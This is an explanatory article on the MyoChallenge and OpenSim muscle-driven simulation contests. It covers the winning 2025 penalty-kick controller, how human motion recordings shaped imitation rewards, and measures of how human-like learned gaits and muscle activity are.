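To find out whether standard methods would have been enough, Wang and colleagues trained four controllers on the soccer task themselves. Two used PPO and two used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which reuses old attempts as DDPG does and also rewards the controller for keeping its actions varied. One controller in each pair set muscles in groups. In 100 Phase 1 attempts, none of the four kept its trunk upright, walked or kicked the ball. Each had trained for only 10 million steps, while the second-placed table tennis team used a billion. A short run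 with default settings was therefore not enough for this task, but a long run might have got further.

### Turning a walker into a kicker

Servette MyoClub began with KINESIS, a controller that had already learned to walk by imitating recordings of people, and retrained it until it could kick. A controller the team trained from scratch with the same reward failed completely, because it had to learn to balance, walk and kick all at once.

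KINESIS receives a target posture as part of its observation and moves the body towards it. To make it walk to a chosen spot, the team set the pelvis's target to that spot and the target for every other body part to its current position. The only remaining mismatch was at the pelvis, and the controller walked to reduce it. The training reward for each step was

reward = previous distance to the spot − current distance to the spot

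with a bonus for coming within 0.1 metres. This avoids a trap that had caught several teams in earlier rounds, since a body that stands still earns nothing. Pacing to and fro earns nothing either, because each step away loses as much as the step back gains.

The team then made the ball the target and replaced the reward with the ball's speed towards the goal. The reward was zero unless that speed was at least 0.01 metres per second and no smaller than the ball's sideways speed. For example, a ball that left at 5 metres per second towards the goal and 2 sideways gave a reward of 5, while one that left at 3 towards the goal and 4 sideways gave 0.

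Unlike the official score, this reward gives partial credit for a weak or badly aimed kick. It also accepts any kick within 45 degrees of straight ahead, although from 11 metres the posts are only about 18 degrees to either side. A hard kick at 30 degrees would earn a high reward and miss the goal by nearly three metres. Wang and colleagues also mention a reward for scoring. They say that this reward, the off-centre starts and the goalkeeper's random movement led the controller to eventually learn to kick towards the corners.

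This controller scored in about 25 per cent of attempts under the contest's evaluation settings, but the team could not submit it because it needed 453 observations in the KINESIS format, which the contest's software did not supply. The team therefore used it as a teacher for a second network, the student, which received only the observations the contest provided.

The team first recorded the teacher's attempts, kept the ones that ended in a successful kick, and trained the student to output the same muscle signals. A well-known weakness of copying from recordings is that the student's small mistakes lead the body into postures the teacher never reached, and the recordings contain no examples of how to recover from them. The team therefore let the student control the body while the teacher computed, from the same simulated state, the signals it would have sent, and the student learned from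 those corrections. This method is called on-policy behaviour cloning because the examples come from the student's own attempts.

The student scored in 34 per cent of attempts, nine percentage points more than its teacher. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contest's observations and the random starting positions in training may have helped. Chance may also have contributed, since two equally good controllers would differ by at least this much about one time in six if each figure came from 100 attempts.

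Finally, the team trained the student with PPO for another 100,000 steps, keeping the updates small and penalising departures from the teacher's signals. The scoring rate stayed at about 34 per cent while energy use fell substantially, which could have decided the ranking in a closer contest.

### Planning and muscle groups

The best table tennis entries relied heavily on hierarchical planning, in which one program sets a goal for the body and another computes the muscle signals to reach it. For example, a planner predicts where the ball will arrive and at what angle the paddle should meet it, and a second controller moves the arm to match. Servette MyoClub's finished kicker used a single network, with no separate planner, to convert observations into signals for all 290 muscles. Only its training was hierarchical, in that the body learned to walk before it learned to kick.

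The team did not use muscle synergies either, the fixed groups of muscles that had helped entrants in 2024. After the contest, it tested whether its controller could have worked with them. It recorded the muscle signals from 1,000 attempts and used principal component analysis to find the patterns that account for most of the variation. Fifty patterns accounted for 95 per cent of it. From this result alone, a controller with 50 adjustable groups might seem enough.

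The team then ran the same controller but kept only the largest patterns in the signals it sent to the muscles. It needed at least 120 patterns to recover 95 per cent of its normal performance. The 70 or so patterns beyond the first fifty were small, but performance evidently depended on them, perhaps because they helped the body balance on one leg while the other swung. Wang and colleagues conclude that grouping muscles may discard small adjustments that matter.

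The experiment is good evidence about this controller, which had learned with all its muscles available, but weaker evidence about synergies in general, because a controller trained with only 50 groups from the start might have found a way to kick that did not need the others.

### A slow approach and a small kick

In their proposal, the organisers, Wang and colleagues, predicted that the task would require "balance, foot targeting, force generation, and rapid whole-body coordination". The winning team's simulated body walked slowly to the ball and kicked it gently. This was enough in Phase 1, because the goalkeeper did not move and the body had 20 seconds. In Phase 2 the team's scoring rate fell to 32 per cent.

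The speed needed to beat a goalkeeper that follows the ball suggests why. If the small kick always beat a stationary goalkeeper, beat half of the randomly moving ones and never beat a follower, it would score 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 32.5 per cent of the time in the hidden evaluation, but 75 per cent with the practice settings for Phase 2. Other combinations could also produce 32 per cent, and Wang and colleagues do not break the result down by goalkeeper. They write that the finished controller "consistently converted" kicks against all three types, which is hard to reconcile with missing two out of three.

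The organisers' description stops at the kick, so it is unclear whether the body stayed on its feet afterwards. Staying upright after the kick had no benefit under the rules, but it did in the team's training. In the final stage of training, an attempt ended early if the body lost its balance, so a fall just after the kick would have lost the reward for a goal if the ball had not yet reached the net. This matters for a slow ball, which at 3 metres per second takes nearly four seconds to travel 11 metres.

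Under the success criterion, a body could have scored by falling against the ball or pushing it into the net with a shin. Wang and colleagues report no such shortcuts and no changes to the rules during the contest. Only one team scored, so there were few opportunities to find a loophole.

The small kick was a legitimate solution because the organisers had asked only for goals, though they had hoped for athletic movement. They acknowledge that a human kicker, by contrast, swings the body's segments in sequence and stretches muscles and tendons just before they shorten. Part of this difference comes from the model's rigid tendons, which no controller could have stretched during the backswing. The ten-second limit also mattered less than it might seem, because a slow walk still left enough time for the ball to roll into the net.

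### No sign of a 2026 round

MyoChallenge was not among the 16 competitions that NeurIPS (2026) announced in July, its first absence since the series began in 2022. No round appears to have taken place elsewhere by early October. NeurIPS described the selection as highly competitive but did not list rejected proposals, so it is unclear whether the MyoChallenge organisers applied.

Wang and colleagues expect further editions. They want to move the simulation from ordinary processors to graphics processors, which can run many more copies of the body at once. Servette MyoClub needed about 14 days to train its Phase 1 kicker, a serious obstacle for a team without a large computer. The penalty kick remains available in MyoSuite for anyone who wants to try to beat 32 per cent.

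## What human motion data contributed to the entries

The 2017 rules banned recordings of human movement. By 2025 the organisers were supplying them, though entrants had been slow to use them. Recordings could save a great deal of computing, but the winners of all three OpenSim rounds did not use them. The team that scored in 2025 based its kicker on recordings of people walking.

### From a ban to a motion library

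The preliminary contest and the 2017 round both banned recordings of human motion, partly to stop entrants from steering the body along a copied run. Kidziński and colleagues also wanted to find out whether modern optimisation methods could search the huge space of muscle commands efficiently "without using any experimental data". Biomechanics researchers could already estimate the muscle activity behind a recorded movement, but those estimates could not predict a new movement in unfamiliar surroundings. Controllers built from simulated reflexes could generate walking, but experts had to design much of them by hand. The ban also let the contest test the organisers' conjecture that realistic muscles would produce realistic movement, since a natural gait copied from a runner would not have supported it.

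In 2018 the organisers lifted the ban on human motion data so that entrants could train faster. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics*, they wanted to encourage methods for problems with many muscles, delayed responses and plenty of experimental data, but hardly anyone used the data. The software's instructions for 2019, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Reinforcement learning environments with musculoskeletal models*, also allow its use, next to a line about a prosthetic leg that the 2019 body no longer had. The organisers supplied recordings that year, but none of the three best teams used them, possibly because steady walking and running have little in common with the hardest parts of that task, turning round and stopping at a goal.

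The MyoChallenge organisers never required entrants to use recordings of human motion. Their 2023 proposal to NeurIPS invited "any type of controller", and their call for entries *Participate in MyoChallenge '24 at NeurIPS 2024* (2024) mentioned "data-driven methods". In 2025 MyoChallenge offered entrants a library of motion and a tool that converted any uploaded video into the movements of a simulated skeleton. Wang and colleagues also pointed entrants to public collections of motion capture, which are recordings of people's movements made with cameras or sensors, but still regarded learning by trial and error in the simulator as the main challenge.

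### How a recording becomes a reward

Entrants first fit a recording of human motion to the simulated skeleton, which gives them a target posture for every moment of the movement. During training, the reward at each time step is higher the closer the simulated body is to the target posture.

KINESIS, the walking controller behind the 2025 winner, learned from a reward with four parts. Wang and colleagues list their weights as 0.6 for matching the positions of the body parts, 0.2 for matching their velocities, 0.1 for staying upright and 0.1 for using the muscles sparingly. Rewards of this type usually convert each tracking error into a number between 0 and 1:

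term = exp(−k · e)

Here e is the average squared error, and k sets how fast the reward drops as the error grows. KINESIS uses a k of 200 for positions and 5 for velocities. The invented cases below assume this form, with position errors in metres and velocity errors in metres per second.

| Simulated body | Position error | Velocity error | Position reward | Velocity reward | Total, out of 0.8 |
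|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the recording closely | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Follows it loosely | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Stands still while the recorded person walks away | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A motionless body gets 0.1 for being upright, but one that follows the motion data closely gets about eight times as much. By contrast, several entrants in 2017 and 2018 had trouble because their training rewards or the official score gave a body many points for standing still.

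An imitation reward also gives the learner more information than a score such as distance. In their slides on the 2024 round, Wang and colleagues write that human motion data eases credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many earlier muscle commands caused a later success or fall. If a body puts its foot down badly and falls half a second later, a distance reward does not change until the fall, while an imitation reward drops as soon as the foot leaves its recorded path.

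### Three walking clips in 2018

Lance Rane, who finished seventh in 2018, used recordings of non-amputees walking in a straight line at 1.36 metres per second. He resampled them into three clips with average speeds of 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 metres per second. If he only changed the playback speed, a stride that took 1.1 seconds in the recording took about 2 seconds in the slowest clip. People also shorten their strides when they slow down, so the slowest and fastest clips may have only roughly approximated human walking.

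Rane next fitted the clips to the contest's model. For each marker on the recorded walker, he placed a matching one on the model, except where the model lacked that body part, and used OpenSim to find the postures that best aligned the two sets. He then applied computed muscle control, an OpenSim method that calculates muscle excitations to drive a model through a given motion.

Rane tried training a network to output the excitations that matched each posture, but this failed. He suspected the cause was the extra motors that the computed muscle control method adds to the body to make sure it finds a solution. The contest's body had no such motors, so the calculated excitations alone would probably not have kept it upright.

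He therefore trained the controller by reinforcement learning, with PPO, and used the clips in the reward:

reward = 0.7 · imitation + 0.3 · goal

The imitation term measured how closely the joint angles and speeds matched the clip, and the goal term measured how well the body followed the commanded velocity. At each step, the program used the clip whose speed was nearest to the command. For example, it used the 1.25 metres per second clip for a command of 1.4 metres per second. Rane found that the choice of weights had a large effect on learning.

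The clips also supplied starting positions. Each training attempt began at a random moment in a clip, with the body in that posture and its muscles at the lengths and activations that computed muscle control had produced. This technique, known as reference state initialisation, lets a controller practise the middle of a stride before it can get there by itself. Without it, Rane's controllers scored fairly well but learned mostly to stand still.

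After this first phase, Rane removed the imitation term and continued training on the goal alone. In an invented example, one body copies the clip, including the rise and fall in speed within each stride, and earns 0.95 for imitation and 0.90 for the goal. Another moves at a constant speed and earns 0.60 and 1.00. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the copying body leads by 0.94 to 0.72, but without the imitation term the constant-speed body leads by 1.00 to 0.90. Rane reports that this second phase raised the score slightly and thinks the uneven speed of human walking may be the reason.

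Rane's finished controller responded only to the state of the body and the command, and did not replay the clips. In some earlier work, the network received a signal for how far through the recording it should be. Rane's controller walked at speeds between and beyond those of the clips, and it could turn while changing speed even though none of the clips included a turn. Rane thought recordings of turns might have improved it further, but he had none.

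### How much computing the clips saved

Rane's controller passed 9,700 points after ten hours on a four-core computer. It finished with 9,853, 128 fewer than the winner, after about 100 processor-hours in total, compared with NNAISENSE's 130,000. A motionless body scored 8,440, and Rane's gain over that score was about 92 per cent of the winner's. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* describes his training as quicker "by a few orders of magnitude".

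The two teams that finished next to Rane are a fairer comparison because they had nearly the same score. Their figures below are the number of processor cores they reported using for simulation multiplied by the training time.

| Entry | Place | Recordings | Processor-hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNAISENSE | 2 | None | 130,000 | 9,950 |
| JetBrains Research | 6 | None | up to 1,500 | 9,865 |
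| Lance Rane | 7 | Three clips | 100 | 9,853 |
| Aditya Bhatt | 8 | None | 290 to 500 for one run | 9,852 |

Bhatt's entry combined several training runs, so it used more computing in total than the table shows. Even so, the recordings seem to have cut the computing Rane needed for the same score by a factor of between three and fifteen, rather than a thousand. NNAISENSE used most of its extra computing to gain the last hundred points.

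Rane reports that performance collapsed when he left out either the imitation reward or the starting positions. This held for his method and small computing budget, but Bhatt and the JetBrains team matched his score without any recordings. In that contest, recordings mainly reduced the amount of computing needed.

### Recordings of 120 people and a body with a prosthesis

MSKBioDyn's winning 2024 controller imitated the full-body movements of 120 people walking on flat ground, stairs and slopes. The recordings were probably Gait120, a dataset from the same KAIST laboratory. *Comprehensive human locomotion and electromyography dataset* (Boo, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes its subjects as 120 healthy men aged 20 to 59, who walked on level ground, went up and down stairs and slopes, sat down and stood up. The laboratory's page lists both the dataset and the contest win but does not link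 them, so the identification is based on the number of people, the matching terrains and the shared laboratory.

Gait120 contains 6,882 movement cycles, about eight per person for each of its seven tasks. If a cycle lasts a little over a second on average, the whole collection is about two hours of movement. That would fit the Wang and colleagues poster, where the organisers describe the winner's recordings as a "small amount of human motion data".

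These recorded walkers had two healthy legs, whereas the simulated body had one intact leg and a prosthesis whose motors the controller could not command directly. Wang and colleagues do not explain on their poster how the team handled this difference. Matching the postures would have been fairly easy, because the prosthesis had a knee and an ankle, so each recorded joint angle had a counterpart on the model.

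The reward is harder to transfer. If it included the angle of the prosthetic knee, the controller would gain or lose reward for a joint that it could influence only indirectly, by swinging the thigh or shifting weight onto the leg. The contest's rules allowed entrants to avoid this by rewarding only the biological joints for matching the recorded motion. They could also adjust the settings of the prosthesis until its motors roughly reproduced the recorded angles, then train the muscle control to work with it.

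The organisers' claim that the controller generalised to unseen terrain can apply only to the rough sections of the track, because the recordings covered the other three kinds of ground. The controller also went beyond its data by walking with a prosthesis, which the recorded walkers probably did not wear. The poster does not give separate results for each type of ground, so it is unclear how well the controller coped with the rough sections.

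The recordings also replaced the shaping rewards that earlier teams had designed by hand, because a body that crosses its legs or keeps its knees straight departs from the recorded posture. Entrants still have to choose the weights, however, and Rane's experience suggests that those choices matter.

### Recorded walking and an unrecorded kick

For the 2025 penalty kick, Servette MyoClub retrained KINESIS, which had learned from 1.8 hours of human locomotion in the KIT-Locomotion dataset. KINESIS consists of three expert networks and a fourth network that chooses among them. The team kept only the expert with the most training, which specialised in walking forwards. With the ball's position set as its target, this expert walked to the ball and touched it without further training.

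The team therefore got balance and walking from the recordings, but the kick came from the reward for ball speed. The team mentions no recorded kicks in its account. The organisers' video tool could have supplied some, and Wang and colleagues illustrate the tool with a penalty kick. A recorded kick might have taught the body a longer backswing and a faster strike, but the body could not have copied it exactly because it has no arms or elastic tendons.

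Servette MyoClub later succeeded in training its student network to copy the teacher's muscle signals, an approach that had failed for Rane in 2018. The results probably differed because Servette MyoClub's signals came from a controller that had already kicked goals with the same muscles in the same simulator, while Rane's came from a calculation that relied on extra motors.

The student did not have to copy the teacher's signals exactly. Wang and colleagues report a mean squared difference of about 0.019 between the two, or typically about 0.14 per muscle. Because muscles are redundant, some of those differences probably had no effect on the movement.

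This entry needed a lot of computation even with recordings. The stages from imitation to kicking took about 14 days on 128 processor threads and one graphics processor, or about 43,000 thread-hours. In 2017, NNAISENSE used about the same number of processor-hours, without recordings, to train a body with 18 muscles, compared with 290 in this entry.

The team tried and failed to train a kicker from scratch, which shows that the kick needed a controller that could already walk. That controller may not have had to learn from recordings, since Baidu's curriculum, which progressed from a fast run to a slow walk, had produced stable walkers without them. Nobody has reported trying this curriculum on the 290-muscle body, so it is unclear whether recordings were necessary or only the quickest way to get a walker.

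### What imitation leaves undecided

An imitation reward depends mainly on posture and speed, so it hardly constrains muscle activity. In the KINESIS reward, two bodies that move identically get the same position and velocity terms, and only the energy term, which has a weight of 0.1, can differ. That term rewards low muscle activity, whether or not it matches the activity of the person in the recording.

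Closing this gap requires measurements of muscle activity and an additional reward for matching them, as in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. Gait120 includes such measurements for the right leg, so MSKBioDyn may have been able to do this, but the poster mentions only recorded body movements.

A more serious problem is that, in both prosthesis rounds, the entries that used motion recordings used those of people with intact legs. The 2018 organisers had objected to simulations that hold the body to a recorded motion. An imitation reward is a milder version of that constraint, because it lets the body depart from the recording but penalises it for doing so.

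The 2018 body could make up for the missing calf push on its right side by using its hip muscles more or by spending longer on the healthy leg. Both adjustments could move the joints away from the recorded angles. An imitation reward would therefore discourage the kind of adaptation the organisers hoped to study.

Rane's second phase reduced this problem because removing the imitation term left the controller free to change its gait. The phase still started from a copied gait, however, and this kind of training mostly finds improvements close to its starting point. Rane describes the result as natural walking, which suited the contest. A prosthesis designer could not conclude from it that a real wearer would walk the same way.

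Recordings of people with amputations would be a better guide, but they would reflect the devices those people wore and the habits they had formed. To predict the effect of a new device, a designer would still need a controller that can depart from its recordings when there is good reason to. Comparing controllers trained with and without the imitation term on the same prosthesis would be useful, since any feature that appears only with the term probably comes from the recordings and not from the body.

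### Winning without recordings

Six entries finished ahead of Rane in 2018, and none of them used recordings successfully. But recordings would probably have prevented NNAISENSE's backward walking and one-legged hopping. Under Rane's reward weights, a hopper that followed the command perfectly would have earned the full 0.3 for the goal but little of the 0.7 for imitation.

Baidu's team won again in 2019, also without recordings. Clips of people walking straight ahead would not have taught its controller to turn 180 degrees in a single step. An imitation reward might have made the turn harder to discover, because the body has to depart from the recorded stride to turn. Rane's controller did learn to turn, but it only had to change direction by up to 22.5 degrees at a time.

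Firework used no motion recordings, but its shaped rewards and its selection of gaits by eye gave its controller some of the information about human movement that a recording would have contained. These ruled out a crab walk without fixing the knee angle at every moment.

Entrants may find it harder to do without motion recordings when the body has more muscles. The only team to score a goal in 2025 used recordings, while the organisers' four attempts to learn the task from scratch never produced walking. But those attempts were short, and the task was also harder because the body had to balance a flexible trunk and kick a ball. No organiser of a muscle-driven round for legs ran the same task with and without recordings using the same amount of computing, which would be the cleanest way to measure what the data contributes.

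For future editions, Wang and colleagues plan to draw on pretrained controllers from recent work on motion imitation. Entrants who start with one would have human walking built in before training. This would let more teams attempt tasks such as the penalty kick, but the organisers could no longer use the results to test their original conjecture that realistic muscles alone lead to realistic movement.

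## How closely the gaits match human walking and running

Before 2017, researchers had used reinforcement learning to make simulated humanoids walk, but the movements looked unrealistic. Kidziński and colleagues suspected that one reason was the motors at the humanoids' joints. They conjectured that the same learning methods would give more realistic results with biologically accurate models and actuators. *Simulating human walking*, a later study, similarly attributes the large upper-body movements and odd postures of earlier learned walkers partly to a lack of biomechanical models.

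A direct test of the conjecture would train a muscle-driven and a motor-driven version of the same body, using the same algorithm on the same task, and compare both with people. No round included a motor-driven body, so the contests can only test the stronger idea that muscles are enough to produce human-like movement. The evidence is against that idea, since bodies with realistic muscles hopped in 2017, walked backwards in 2018 and side-stepped to their goals in 2019. Muscles may still make learned movement more human than motors would, but the contests cannot show by how much.

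### Measuring realism

The most common measure is the angle of each joint over the gait cycle. Researchers average many cycles into one curve and compare it with the average curve from a group of people. Correlation measures whether the two curves rise and fall together, but it ignores their size and level. If a person's knee bends from 0 to 60 degrees and a simulated knee bends from 20 to 50 with the same timing, the correlation is perfect even though the simulated leg never straightens. An average error in degrees would reflect the difference.

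Another option is to measure the share of the gait cycle in which the simulated curve stays within one standard deviation of the human average. If people's angles follow a normal distribution, about 68 per cent of people fall within that band at any moment, so even an ordinary person would score only about 0.68 out of 1.

Ground reaction forces, the forces with which the ground pushes back on the feet, come from plates in the floor. In human walking, the vertical force under each foot has two peaks, one when the leg takes the body's weight and one when it pushes off. The total force under both feet follows from the movement alone:

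total force = mass × (acceleration of the centre of mass + gravity)

A simulated body that copied a person's movement exactly would have the right total ground force whatever its muscles did. Ground forces help detect small errors in acceleration and check how weight passes from one foot to the other, but they reveal little about the muscles.

Researchers compare simulated muscle activity with electromyography (EMG), which records the electrical activity of muscles, usually through electrodes on the skin. Signal strength depends on the skin and the position of the electrode, so researchers usually scale each muscle's curve by its own peak, which limits the comparison to timing and shape. A correlation also ignores any constant added to a curve. A simulated body that held every muscle at 30 per cent activation and added a normal walking pattern on top would correlate perfectly with the EMG,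 even though the constant effort would tire it out. Surface electrodes also pick up deep muscles such as the psoas poorly.

People's EMG patterns differ, so a fair comparison needs a human ceiling, which is how well people's patterns correlate with each other. *KINESIS* used the correlations between all 36 pairs of nine subjects. *Arnold* (2025), a study of one controller for many muscle-driven tasks, correlated each of nine subjects with the average of the other eight. An average is smoother than one person's curve, so the second method should give a higher ceiling, and the same controller could look closer to human in one study than in the other.

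The last common measure is metabolic energy per distance:

cost = energy spent ÷ (body mass × distance)

A 75-kilogram person who spends 300 watts while walking at 1.25 metres per second uses 300 ÷ (75 × 1.25) = 3.2 joules per kilogram per metre. Researchers estimate a person's energy use from the oxygen they breathe and a simulated body's from a formula applied to its muscles, so the comparison depends on the formula. Two very different gaits can also use the same energy per kilogram per metre. The effort penalties in the competitions were even cruder, because a sum of squared activations counts a small muscle at half activation the same as a large one.

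### Right angles, wrong muscles

Two calf muscles push the toes down at the end of a step. The soleus crosses only the ankle, while the gastrocnemius also crosses the knee and bends it. Suppose the push-off needs an ankle torque of 100 newton-metres and both muscles pull 5 centimetres from the joint's centre. A person might use 1,500 newtons from the soleus and 500 from the gastrocnemius, which gives 2,000 × 0.05 = 100 newton-metres. A controller might swap the two forces and produce the same ankle torque.

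Suppose the gastrocnemius pulls 2 centimetres from the centre of the knee, with a force of 500 newtons in the person and 1,500 in the simulation. It then bends the person's knee with a torque of 10 newton-metres and the simulated knee with 30. To keep the simulated knee moving as the person's does, the controller has to cancel the extra 20 newton-metres with the muscles at the front of the thigh, which must pull with another 500 newtons if they act 4 centimetres from the centre of the knee. The joint angles and ground forces then match the person's, but the controller has used the wrong calf muscle and a thigh muscle that the person did not need.

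Trained controllers produce mismatches of this kind on a larger scale. *Fast Muscle-Driven Whole-Body Motion Tracking with a Differentiable World Model* (He, Bakowicz and colleagues, 2026) trained controllers to copy recorded movements with two whole-body models, including the 700-muscle body that Wei and colleagues had used. It also tested the published controller from *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic* (2026), which moves a 354-muscle body. The paper compared each controller's average gait cycle, from walking along straight paths, with two sets of human recordings. The knee angles correlated with the human ones at 0.90 to 0.98, but the muscle activations correlated at about 0.1 with one EMG dataset and about 0 with the other.

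The two EMG datasets correlated with each other at 0.87, so the EMG data did not cause the mismatch. While walking, the MuscleMimic controller never activated the gluteus maximus or the vastus lateralis, a large muscle at the front of the thigh. All the controllers also tensed opposing muscles at the same time. Mean activation was 0.27 in the 700-muscle body and between 0.42 and 0.49 in the other body.

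Part of the mismatch arose because the simulated activations came late. When He and colleagues shifted them about 150 milliseconds earlier, the correlations rose to between 0.30 and 0.55. They suspect the simulated muscles caused the delay, because controllers from two different training methods needed the same shift. In a real muscle, force lags behind the electrical signal, but in MuJoCo it follows the activation at once. They still treat the unshifted figures as the proper measure, because choosing the best shift afterwards inflates every controller's correlations.

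Wei and colleagues had obtained a correlation of 0.48 from plain copying with the same 700-muscle model. The two results are hard to compare because Wei and colleagues used EMG from the man whose walk the controllers copied, while He and colleagues used averages over other people.

### The organisers' verdict on 2019

Song and colleagues consider a controller more plausible if its joint movements, forces and muscle activity resemble a person's. They also propose harder tests, such as whether the body reacts to an unexpected push, or adapts to weaker muscles, an assistive device or new terrain, as a person's would. They think a controller that cannot walk stably with realistic muscles and nerve delays probably lacks something important about human control.

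They assessed the 2019 entries qualitatively and judged that even the winner's walk was less like human walking than the gaits earlier simulations had produced with simpler controllers or by optimising a single movement. They were not surprised, because the contest required starting, turning, walking and stopping, and a controller that must do all four is harder to perfect for any one of them.

The contest's 22-muscle body could produce a more human gait than any entrant found, so it does not explain the shortfall. The organisers had chosen it because an earlier controller, built from simulated reflexes with 80 adjustable parameters, had already made it walk, run, climb stairs and turn moderately. When researchers tuned that controller to minimise metabolic energy use, its joint movements, forces and muscle activity were human-like, and it responded to disturbances much as people do.

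For future work, Song and colleagues suggest imitation learning, or a larger controller whose lower level already walks naturally. They also point out that models of human movement mostly lack motor learning and the higher-level control that plans a route and interprets the surroundings.

### Natural walking from a reward

Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, tried to get human-like walking without giving the controller any recordings to copy. They trained four bodies, including MyoLeg, on one reward:

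reward = speed − effort − pain

The speed term was 1 at speeds of 1.2 metres per second or faster, and exp(−(v − 1.2)²) at lower speeds v. A motionless body earned 0.24 of the maximum per step, compared with 0.84 under the 2018 score. The effort term penalised the cube of the muscle activations, sudden changes in excitation and the number of active muscles.

The pain term penalised joints pressed against their limits and ground forces above 1.2 times body weight. Without it, the bodies saved effort by pushing the knee far backwards and standing on a locked leg. Several controllers in 2017 had also walked on straight legs.

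Training collapsed when a strong effort penalty applied from the start, so the program raised the penalty's weight only while the body walked well and lowered it when the walking got worse. Baidu's team had also delayed its effort penalty in 2019.

Schumacher and colleagues measured realism as the share of the gait cycle that fell within one standard deviation of the human average. They also tested most of the controllers on sloping tiles that were not used in training.

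| Controller and body | Muscles | Simulator | Match with people | Distance on slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexes, planar body | 18 | Hyfydy | 0.68 | 2.5 m |
| Learned, planar body | 18 | Hyfydy | 0.67 | 10.4 m |
| Learned, three-dimensional body | 22 | Hyfydy | 0.73 | 5.6 m |
| Learned, three-dimensional body | 90 | Hyfydy | 0.50 | 10.6 m |
| Learned, MyoLeg | 80 | MuJoCo | 0.43 | not tested |

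Hyfydy is a fast simulator that models muscles and ground contact in about as much detail as OpenSim. By the measure above, the two smaller models matched the human average about as closely as an ordinary person would, but the two larger ones did not. MyoLeg also swayed from side to side and lacked the two peaks in ground force.

These figures are best cases, because Schumacher and colleagues report the most human-like controller from ten training runs. They used no human data in the training itself, but they chose the weights of the reward terms by comparing the resulting gaits with human recordings. The measure also doesn't fully capture how natural a gait looks, since they judged the reflex controller's gait more natural than the learned one even though the two scored almost the same.

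The planar body is similar to the 2017 contest's, with the same number of muscles and degrees of freedom, and both are based on a 1990 model of the leg. The comparison is loose because the planar body walked and the 2017 body ran, but it suggests that entrants in 2017 could have got more human gaits from their body with a different reward.

A journal version, *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking* (Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues, 2025), reports that the approach controls up to 90 muscles without recordings and handles varied unseen terrain.

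Running learned from a simple reward has also become more human-like. The sprinting model that Lee and colleagues trained had realistic joint movements and ground forces, but its muscle activations correlated with human EMG at only 0.42 on average. The correlation was 0.19 for the gluteus medius, a muscle at the side of the hip, and −0.44 for the tibialis anterior, which lifts the foot. The model kept the tibialis anterior active while the leg swung forward, whereas the human runners used it just after the foot landed.

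Even methods that start from a person's measured motion often match EMG poorly, so a correlation of 0.42 is less weak than it looks. Lee and colleagues cite a study of walking that compared such methods with EMG in 40 combinations of muscle and speed. Static optimisation, which picks the muscle activations that need the least effort at each moment, exceeded a correlation of 0.5 in six combinations, and computed muscle control did so in eleven.

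### Rewards, bodies, recordings or better learning

After the 2017 round, Kidziński and colleagues proposed making the gaits more natural with a more complete body model whose hips could swing sideways, a reward that accounted for energy use, and better learning algorithms. The 2018 round added the sideways hip movement and a small effort penalty, but its entries still included one that walked backward and one that hopped on one leg. Other researchers rely on recorded movement for this.

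One way to decide between these explanations is to score a human gait under the same reward. If it scored higher than the learned gait, the learning algorithm failed to find it, and if it scored lower, the reward or the body is at fault. The reward seems to have been at fault in 2018, when Baidu's natural-looking walk and the backward walker scored almost the same. The side steps of 2019 look more like a failure of learning, since Song and colleagues regard them as a local optimum. Neither group of organisers reports scoring a recorded human walk.

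Schumacher and colleagues provide the best evidence that better rewards make gaits more human-like. When they removed parts of their reward, no reduced version gave human-like movement with low muscle activity in all four bodies. They also tried rewarding low metabolic energy or low energy per distance, as theories of human walking would recommend. Some of these controllers used little muscle activity but moved less like people than those trained on the full reward.

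Schumacher and colleagues conjecture that saving energy is too weak an incentive when the learning algorithm is this flexible. A reflex controller with 80 parameters can produce only a limited range of gaits, and those that use the least energy may happen to be human-like. A neural network can produce far more, including low-energy gaits that nobody uses. If so, a better learning algorithm would make the gaits less human-like.

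The mismatch may instead come from the body model, even if the energy objective is right. MyoLeg's rigid tendons cannot store energy, so its most energy-efficient gait may differ from a person's. The 90-muscle Hyfydy body, which has elastic tendons, matched people better than MyoLeg did (0.50 versus 0.43). The two bodies also differed in muscle geometry, feet and trunk, so the tendons may not be the reason. More muscles did not by themselves improve the match, since the 22-muscle body matched best.

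Errors in a body model can also affect its muscle activations. The version of the *KINESIS* body with abdominal muscles matched EMG less well than the simpler version without them, and the researchers' collaborators later found that the upper body of the version with abdominal muscles was unrealistically heavy. A better muscle model might also bring activations closer to EMG in the case of the 150-millisecond delay that He and colleagues found, without any change in training.

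Training on recorded human movement improves the visible gait most reliably. *KINESIS* trained two MyoLeg controllers with the same kind of network to reach target points, one after it had learned to imitate people and the other from scratch. The first walked with both legs in a regular cycle, while the second kept one leg stiff on the ground and pushed itself along with the other.

*KINESIS* also compared its imitator with two controllers trained without recordings. The imitator matched EMG significantly better during forward walking. Its joint angles were only slightly closer to human ones and still differed from them more than people differ from one another. The researchers infer that imitation brings muscle activity closer to human patterns by more than the better joint angles would explain.

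This inference is open to doubt because the imitation reward also penalised muscle activity and the controllers differed in their training methods, so the recordings may not be the only cause. The results of He and colleagues also count against it. Their controllers learned from more than 900 recorded clips and followed new ones with an average joint error of 3.4 degrees, but their muscle activity did not resemble EMG. Adding an effort penalty lowered mean activation from 0.26 to 0.035, but the correlation with the better-matching EMG dataset rose only from 0.17 to 0.25, and failures rose from 3 to 22 of the 108 test clips.

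Imitation does not always reproduce even the joint movements. In *Learning to Ascend Stairs and Ramps* (2022), Adriaenssens, Raveendranathan and Carloni trained an OpenSim model to copy recordings of people climbing. The correlation between the model's knee and ankle movements and the recordings was 0.82 on stairs but only 0.58 on ramps.

The argument for better learning rests partly on the curriculum that won in 2018 and 2019, and on the reflex controller that produced a more human gait with the 2019 body. He and colleagues also found that their trained controllers could do better, since refining each action during the movement, without further training, lowered the position error by 26 per cent. This refinement made the controllers copy the skeleton's movement more closely, but He and colleagues do not report whether the muscle activity became more human.

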